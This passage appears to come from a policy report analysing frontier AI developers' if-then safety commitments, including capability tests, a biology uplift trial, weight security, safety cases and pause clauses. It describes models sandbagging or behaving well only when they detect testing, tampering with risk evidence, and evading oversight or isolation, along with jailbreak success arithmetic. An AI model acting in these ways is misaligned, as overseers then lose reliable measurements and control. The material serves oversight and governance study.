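A model that passes its limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, because helping people in a controlled setting is different from raising the risk in the world. But the developer would have no practical test left to show that the capability is missing. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and act accordingly, even if the safeguards are burdensome.

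This is better than arguing about the result afterwards. It helps less when the limit eval itself gives an unclear result. The drafter also still has to choose what counts as a pass.

### The sixfold buffer

Because a model can improve between tests and while a test is running, a developer needs to trigger its safeguards early. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test its models every time their effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of training, and also every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which the feared capability would appear.

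Suppose the feared capability would appear at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and keeps training. The next test, at 4 × 99 = 396 units, triggers. The model is then well past the trigger point, but reaching the feared capability would still take about 1.5 times as much effective compute (600 ÷ 396).

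The worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the testing interval, or 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. With the same buffer, testing at every doubling, as OpenAI promised in 2023, would raise the margin to 3. Testing at every eightfold increase would leave no margin, because the second test would come at 792 units.

Anthropic wanted the margin so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold each year since 2018. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in about six weeks, though a single large training run could use up the margin sooner. The company hoped to finish a full round of testing in about a month, so the margin left only a little time to spare.

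Nobody knew where the 600 was, although the calculation assumes that somebody does. A capability may also appear suddenly instead of growing smoothly with compute.

Effective compute, as the 2023 policy used it, also leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better fine-tuning, prompting and tools. The three-month rule was meant to catch these. Anthropic informally estimated in 2024 that they were equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 3 a year, or about 1.3 every three months. In the worst case, a model could then gain a factor of 4 × 1.3, or roughly 5.3, between tests, which is just inside the sixfold buffer. If tests were six months apart, it could gain a factor of 4 × 1.7, or roughly 6.9, which is outside the buffer.

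In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. It said the three-month deadline had forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Both reasons are sensible, but by the company's own rough estimate, the old buffer would not have covered the new interval.

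Anthropic replaced the preset tests with an argued case that the model was far enough from the threshold. The case had to:

- identify the most likely and most serious ways of misusing the model;
- give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get sufficiently useful help from it; and
- forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

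If Anthropic couldn't make the case that a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Safeguards are therefore the default when test results are inconclusive.

The disadvantage of relying on argument is that outsiders can check a fixed test more easily. Anthropic's current policy relies on argument even more heavily. The company now says it can't specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

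### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence from a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. The funders, which included an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but did not control it.

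Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful, and the trial was too small for this result alone to show that the models didn't help.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The tasks were much harder than they or the forecasters they surveyed had expected, so very few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

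A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 4 successes out of 77 is about 1 to 13 percent, so the result also can't exclude a success rate of 10 percent. The comparison with Karnofsky's tripwire is loose, because these people did only part of the work, as separate tasks, with the laboratory and materials provided. His imagined attacker would have to do more, but would have about six months instead of eight weeks.

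The researchers combined the results from all the tasks using a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, although a benefit is more likely. The people with AI also got further. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

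This result is moderately reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because it makes a very large benefit to typical novices unlikely. But the trial measured what typical novices got out of the models, and a developer testing for a tripwire needs to know what a determined attacker could get. The participants had four hours of training in using AI. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have done better, though heavier users of AI in this trial were not clearly more successful on the one task where the researchers could check.

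The trial can't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Its last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so the evidence was about six months old when it appeared. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required fresh tests after three months, and its 2024 policy after six. Some of the models' weaknesses may also have disappeared. The models frequently gave wrong answers on one core task, and the researchers report that newer models specialised for biology make significantly fewer such errors. People are also getting more used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

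By the time a slow test is finished, developers will usually have replaced the model it tested, as Anthropic complained about a trial it had supported. This doesn't show that a later model would pass. Laboratory trials might be more useful if researchers repeated the same tasks with each new generation of models, because they could then see how much laboratory results improve with a given rise in quiz scores, which a single trial can't show.

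### When tests can no longer rule a capability out

Leading models were already outperforming experts on inexpensive benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues, who chose the models for their trial partly because of those scores. Yet the same models gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. A developer looking only at the benchmarks would have overestimated the practical help. It would also have lost its best argument for safety, which was that its models failed these tests.

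Anthropic warned in a footnote to its 2024 policy that there might be a substantial period when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk. That period soon arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

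Harder tests would restore some of the lost reassurance if models failed them despite trying their best. But according to the same report, models have more often been able to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a test and still does its best gives an accurate measurement of its ability. If it deliberately does worse, failing no longer shows that it lacks the capability, and the case for cheap tests depends on failures showing that. Removing a model's refusal training wouldn't necessarily help, because a model can hold back without refusing anything.

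A model's ability to recognise tests does more immediate damage to tests of how it chooses to behave. A model may behave well only because it can tell it is being watched, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do at other times. This matters most for Anthropic's tripwire on misaligned AI, where part of the safety case is evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage their users. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for this tripwire, but says it can't guarantee this for a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then check whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

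Trials with human participants are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests, because it receives ordinary questions from people with real problems in the lab, but they take the longest to run.

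## Setting the safeguards each tripwire requires

Once tests can no longer rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer's case for going ahead depends on deployment safeguards, which limit what users can do with the model, and on the security of its weights. The "then" part of a commitment has to state how strong both must be, usually before anyone has built the model.

### Stopping users from getting dangerous help

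A developer usually begins by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because jailbreaks get around refusals, it also uses automated systems and human reviewers to monitor for misuse, block answers and close accounts. It can also restrict the most dangerous capabilities to people it has vetted. OpenAI treats each safeguard as support for a separate claim that a developer might try to prove: that malicious users can't get the model's help, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that nobody with access will misuse the model.

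A more drastic option is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper explains that this is hard because the developer would have to find all the relevant material before an expensive training run, and leaving it out might make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something were not yet well established in 2024.

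Refusals and monitoring work better together than alone. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 40 questions, and each attempt gets past the refusals 5 percent of the time. He will need about 800 attempts. If monitors catch only 1 percent of attempts, his chance of going unnoticed is about 0.03 percent. But some jailbreaks work on nearly any request. An attacker who has one needs only 40 attempts, which raises that chance to about 67 percent. Developers therefore also need to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, which Anthropic made a separate requirement in its 2025 policy.

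Developers check these defences with red teams, people who try to get dangerous help from the model as an attacker would. Karnofsky suggests that a red team should certify the safeguards only if it tries and fails to break them. But if a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A red team therefore needs to make many more attempts than the attackers it represents.

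### Stopping thieves from taking the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the standard reference on weight security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so the report groups its recommended measures into five security levels, according to the attacker they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

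| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor authentication, standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
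| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's best operation. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so if the hardware limits output to 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes takes about 23 days. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

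RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Researchers have since worked on what it would involve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with one-way data links, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of a formal standard, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5. These designs and proposals don't show that any developer has reached it.

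In December 2025, METR compared the security that developers' frameworks required. Google DeepMind bases its security levels on RAND's. For the other companies, the last column is an estimate based on the attackers each company names.

| Developer | Tripwire | Required security | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | First levels for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation | Recommended level only | SL2 |
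| Google DeepMind | AI research, substantial acceleration | Recommended level only | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, full automation | Recommended level, if the whole field adopts it | SL4 |
| Anthropic (version replaced in February 2026) | Basic weapons | Protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state operations | About SL3 |
| Microsoft | High risk in any tracked area | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | About SL3 |
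| OpenAI | High in any tracked area | Practices in six areas of security | Unclear |
| xAI | None; applies generally | Protection against "a motivated non-state actor" | About SL3 |
| Meta | Critical | Access for a few experts, with protection as far as "commercially practicable" | Unclear |

Google DeepMind's choice of SL2 for weapons looks low. Karnofsky's example commitment requires that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, but RAND expects a system to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations only from SL3 upwards. SL2 also excludes insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

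Drafters should name the attacker as well as the security level, because companies number their levels differently. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, defines its "security level 2" as making theft highly unlikely, even by terrorists and state-sponsored groups, which is much stricter than RAND's SL2.

Protecting the weights may not be enough for the AI research tripwire. A competitor that learns how a developer trains its models might be able to build a similar one without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the five levels to this knowledge, which is harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Secure storage doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to monitor for it.

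### Three ways to write the "then" part

The most concrete way to set a required safeguard is to list the measures it must include. OpenAI's security standard for High models, for example, requires practices in areas such as access management, secure software development and auditing. With a list, engineers know what to build, and auditors can check that it was built without judging how good the attackers are. But a company can complete every item and still be insecure, because attackers look for weaknesses the list doesn't cover. Lists also go out of date. RAND expected its own recommendations on defences specific to AI to change rapidly, and it warned that an overly prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses.

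Alternatively, a commitment can specify the outcome and let the developer choose the measures. Karnofsky's example does this by requiring that "a determined actor would reliably fail" to get weapons advice. This wording remains useful when attackers change their methods. It is harder to check, though, because reviewers have to infer from red-team results how determined actors would fare, and they may disagree about what those results show.

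Small changes in an outcome's wording can also make a large difference. G42's framework says that a determined actor should not be able to "reliably elicit" weapons advice, which arguably permits an attacker to succeed once in twenty attempts. Karnofsky's wording is stricter, because an attacker with those odds doesn't reliably fail. In 50 independent attempts, he has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A drafter can avoid the ambiguity by stating how much time and money the attacker has and how many successful answers would be too many.

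The third way is to decide case by case, as Google DeepMind did under its 2024 framework. The company has since recommended security levels for many of its tripwires, but it still chooses deployment safeguards for each model. This flexibility is useful because the same capability is less dangerous in a tool for ten vetted laboratories than in a public chatbot, and because researchers are still learning which safeguards work. However, the company then chooses safeguards when it has a finished model and a strong commercial reason to release it. It also loses one of the main benefits of an if-then commitment, which is that staff know what will be required early enough to prepare.

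An if-then commitment should probably bind the developer to an outcome and treat its list of safeguards as a minimum, so that case-by-case decisions can add safeguards but not remove them. Anthropic's 2025 policy came fairly close to this. Its deployment standard required a model to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse and listed seven criteria the company had to satisfy to show this, including red-teaming and monitoring.

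### Showing that the safeguards are sufficient

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a similar document, called a Safeguards Report. The company identifies how the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment and matches each route to safeguards that would block it. For each safeguard, the company decides how to measure performance and what level is required. It then estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

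Without safeguards, the hypothetical model described earlier adds 1.98 expected attacks a year, and the limit is 0.1. If refusals stop 80 percent of these attacks and monitors stop 75 percent of the rest, 5 percent remain. That is about 0.099 expected attacks a year, just within the limit.

That result assumes that monitors still work well against people who have already beaten the refusals, but they may not, because a cleverly disguised request can fool both. If monitors stop only half of the remaining attacks, the residual risk doubles to about 0.2. Theft can raise the risk by a similar amount. Suppose the deployment safeguards work as planned, but there is a 5 percent chance that thieves steal the weights and leak them, giving everyone access for the year. The expected number of attacks is then (0.95 × 0.099) + (0.05 × 1.98), or about 0.19. About half of that risk comes from theft, which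 a safety case covering only deployment would leave out.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind sets a numerical limit in its general standard for release. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's must reduce the added likelihood of such harm to an "acceptable level". Two reviewers could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release a model.

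When judging its safeguards, OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a similar model is already available with weaker safeguards, releasing another may add little danger. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of one release, but if every developer does the same, their small additions may create a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

A safety case can also become outdated when someone discovers a new jailbreak. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to state in advance what evidence would show that a deployed system was still within the accepted range of risk. Google DeepMind revises its safety cases if monitoring after release shows that they need it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again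 before public release.

### Safeguards against the model itself

The safeguards described so far are mostly designed to stop human attackers. They help much less if the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. Such a model might cause harm during training or while employees are using it, so restricting public access could come too late. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities. For AI self-improvement, the High level requires only stronger security controls.

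OpenAI lists five claims that a developer could use to argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own:

- it lacks the ability to act autonomously;
- it has good values;
- it follows instructions;
- people and other AI systems can catch and stop harmful actions; or
- it has no access to the tools it would need.

The first claim becomes harder to defend as models improve. Evidence for the second and third comes largely from tests of behaviour, which a model may recognise as tests. That leaves oversight and restricted access, which can conflict with the model's purpose. A model built to do research may be safer if it can't run code or use a network, but it is also much less useful.

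Google DeepMind's provisional levels for misalignment show why a more capable model may need different safeguards. At the first level, a model can reason well enough to get around basic oversight, so without additional safeguards the company can't rule out that it would undermine human control. At the second, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs and written reasoning, so such monitoring might be an adequate safeguard only at the first level.

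xAI does set a number. Its framework accepts a model for deployment if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. This is easy to check, but a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. xAI plans to add other thresholds, and it would need them to make a convincing case that its models won't escape human control.

Companies have mostly left the safeguards for their highest levels unspecified. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet said what those would be. The promise to halt makes this gap less dangerous, but it also lets OpenAI write the standard after building the model, when a lenient standard would let development resume sooner.

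In August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for code written by models, tighter limits on internet access, and monitors that examine a model's internal activity as well as its actions. The company expects staff to pause an activity if an alert suggests a serious security violation and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a small if-then commitment for cases where the evidence is unclear. OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to include the new safeguards.

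These measures contain a model and detect misbehaviour, but they don't show that the model is trustworthy, and they can fail. OpenAI acknowledged in November that the July incident involving Hugging Face, an AI company, had shown the danger of relying on isolation alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions, and OpenAI tests each new model for this.

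No one has established which safeguards would be sufficient for a model that can improve itself without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", but that condition doesn't specify how to tell whether it has been met. For fully automated AI research, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 but says that the whole field must adopt it, which leaves unclear what the company would do if its competitors refused.

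### Releasing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer any point in securing them. Most deployment safeguards also stop working, because users can undo the refusal training and the developer can't monitor or withdraw a model running on someone else's computer. The main safeguard that could still work is removing dangerous knowledge from the model, but developers don't yet know how to do that reliably.

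Karnofsky's paper considers a rule that would bar developers from openly releasing any model with the weapons tripwire capability. The strongest reason for such a rule is that release is irreversible. A developer can fix a new jailbreak for a model on its own servers, but it can't recall millions of downloaded copies. Without such a rule, requiring protection against theft would also make little sense.

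Karnofsky also gives the case against a ban. Some risks may be serious enough to justify safeguards on closed models but not serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of open ones. A ban would also achieve little if an equally capable open model were already available.

The answer depends on how large the risk is. With the invented figures used earlier, an unsafeguarded model might add $19.8 billion a year in expected damage. Under the lower estimate of 0.0018 extra attacks a year, it would add only $1.8 billion, even if each attack cost $1 trillion. Someone who valued open release at $10 billion a year more than closed release would oppose open release in the first case and support it in the second. People who disagree this much about the danger won't easily agree on a ban.

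The case for barring release of a model's weights also varies between tripwires. Wide access to a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, but advice on making biological weapons has no comparable benefit. Where the evidence is uncertain, waiting is safer, because a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back.

Some company frameworks already restrict release indirectly. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, limits access to a High-risk model to a core research team and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and that the tests should then include fine-tuning. Any commitment that permits open release needs a similar rule.

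## Pausing when the safeguards are not ready

A developer may finish a model before it finishes the safeguards the model needs. If it expects to reach a tripwire in five months but the safeguards will take eight, a pause clause obliges it to hold the model back for the remaining three months.

### What a pause clause has to settle

Whoever drafts the commitment has to decide which activities a pause will stop. If only release stops, customers can't misuse the model, but employees can, thieves can still steal the weights, and the model may cause harm inside the company. If internal use stops too, the main remaining danger is theft. Stopping training prevents the more capable model from existing, but it usually sets the developer back the most because it delays every later model too. A commitment can also restrict a single use. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait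 before using newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The activity a developer commits to pausing determines how early the warning sign must come. The developer can decide whether to release a model after testing the finished version, but has to decide whether to pause training based on a forecast or an early test result.

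The clause also needs a condition for ending the pause. Ideally, the condition names the missing safeguards and requires someone outside the team that is waiting to resume to confirm that they work. Companies often set a vaguer condition. When Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Outsiders can't check whether a company is satisfied or has good reason to be.

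Anthropic's 2023 policy had the broadest pause clause of the early frameworks. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level. The pause would end when it met those requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, while customers kept access to its existing models. The financial promise is important because a company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for its computers may be unable to pause.

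OpenAI's 2023 framework barred release at High but stopped development only at Critical, and even then it allowed work that made the model safer. Any pause clause probably needs this exception, since fixing a model may require more training. But that training can also make the model more capable, so the clause should specify who decides which work qualifies.

Another weakness of scoring models after mitigations was that OpenAI could end a pause simply by becoming more optimistic about its safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, the company first decides what the model can do and then, separately, whether the safeguards are sufficient. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Reaching High therefore gives OpenAI no general reason to stop training.

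Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a better warning sign, early-warning tests meant to trigger before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. If a test triggered before the mitigations were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or else adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. More testing is sensible if the original test was crude, but the company could choose either response, so it could follow this rule without ever pausing.

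If-then commitments also need to cover what a developer should do when a model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy let it use quicker interim measures if they gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. If it couldn't find any, it would replace a deployed model with a weaker one, or delete weights that it couldn't secure. Deletion would destroy a very expensive asset, so the company had a strong incentive to judge an interim measure good enough.

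### Escape clauses

METR noted in 2023 that pause clauses could backfire, because if only cautious developers paused, incautious ones would take the lead. It therefore suggested an escape clause with demanding conditions. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper offered a shorter version, under which a developer might stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was "close to building more capable models than ours".

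Anthropic's own clause became easier to use over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, a competitor's failure to adopt equivalent safeguards could be enough to invoke it.

| Clause | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
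|---|---|---|
| METR's model text, 2023 | Other developers' progress poses unacceptable risks, and it has exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell its employees, board and government authorities that it is using the clause and that its own work is no longer safe; keep working for limits on everyone |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
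| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a tripwire, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic would add little risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and invest significantly in urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, establish that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival |

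METR's disclosure requirements are the most painful. A company would have to tell its government that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. Few executives would sign such a statement if they had an alternative, so the requirement should discourage casual use of the clause. But it also gives a company in difficulty a reason to rewrite its policy instead of using the clause. METR could have reduced this temptation by requiring the same disclosure whenever a company weakens its policy because of competition.

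OpenAI must announce its decision to the public, whereas METR's text names only employees, the board and governments. OpenAI's clause also requires safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's. Suppose two developers both use this clause and score their safeguards on a ten-point scale. A developer at 10 whose rival is at 5 may drop to 6. The rival can't then cite that drop as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, because 6 is still more protective than 5, so the two don't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

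But if a third company releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 2, both of the others may be able to drop to 3. The least careful company that can build the model then sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic never announced that it was using its escape clause. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contains the general promise to pause. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

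The company also stopped setting binding requirements for its higher safety levels. It had intended to require security against state attackers for more capable models, but made this a recommendation to the industry instead. It also dropped its promise to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all the protections it already had and weakened only its promises about future ones.

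Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the two differ greatly. For models that could help develop novel biological weapons, it recommends that developers show that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal the model, which probably means security at RAND's SL4. Anthropic's own promise is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers.

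It recommends controls for automated AI research that are strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plans include unconventional security projects and a central log of all critical development activity. AI systems would search the log for signs of sabotage or theft.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

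- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- **All relevant competitors have strong safety measures.** It will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

Neither of these promises applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and its rivals aren't all careful. Anthropic also hasn't promised to delay a model that crosses only the weapons thresholds. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. In other cases, it promises only to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, without necessarily delaying anything in the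 meantime.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the general pause clause. The roadmap lists dated goals, meant to be ambitious but achievable, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

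The goal was specific enough for readers to see what Anthropic had promised and when. But meeting it did not necessarily make the models safe enough, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

The other replacement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and some of its internal ones, and explains why Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks. If Anthropic thinks the absolute risk is significant, it has to say so, even if its own contribution is small compared with its competitors'.

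If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on competition to justify going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with its rivals', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old escape clause required similar disclosure, but Anthropic no longer has to treat going ahead as an exception.

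Later revisions adjusted the new system but did not restore the general promise to pause. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July, version 3.4 guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, but it also required Anthropic to disclose that it had made redactions in the public version.

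### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky, who became a full-time Anthropic employee in January 2025, led the rewrite. By his account, he and METR wanted three things in 2023, which were urgent work on safeguards, a prototype for regulation, and agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thought companies would work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public standard, even if their promise to meet it wasn't ironclad.

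He believes this worked for jailbreaks. Building Anthropic's filters required teams with different priorities to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. The target was hard but turned out to be achievable.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next capability thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required security against state-backed attackers, and perhaps safeguards that those attackers couldn't jailbreak. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. The policy also created pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed the thresholds.

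He also did not think a unilateral pause would help. He argued that some companies close to the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, so he rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other. A pause might not warn the public either, because Anthropic would have to begin it while its test results were still ambiguous. Given the politics of early 2026, he expected people to dismiss the company as alarmist while its competitors found it easier to recruit and raise money. A company may be more persuasive in proposing that everyone stop while it is winning the race.

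Karnofsky also objects more generally to rigid promises. Anthropic's old security standard led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks the company may have neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and has privately written some of them down, but he isn't confident he could turn them into a good rule.

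Critics replied that this contradicts Karnofsky's 2024 paper. The paper defined if-then commitments partly by a promise to delay development or deployment "if needed", and the definition included no exception for cases where others go ahead. Karnofsky answered that his writing on the subject had always treated regulation as the main goal and had generally discussed escape clauses.

The record mostly supports his account of his aims. He had not proposed that companies pause regardless of what their rivals did. The same paper warned that responsible developers could lose ground to irresponsible ones, and it offered an escape clause for that reason.

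Version 3.0 reverses the default in the 2024 approach. Under the 2024 approach, a developer without adequate safeguards would pause unless it could justify an exception, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic goes ahead unless it can show that one of two special situations applies. If Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, the old rule favours pausing and the new one favours continuing. Anthropic expects to be short of this information, so the default will often decide the outcome.

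Karnofsky acknowledges that he changed his mind about the design. He says he overestimated how much capability tests would reveal and how willing governments would be to act. He would have proposed something far less ambitious in 2023 if he had known that people would treat later revisions as dishonourable.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

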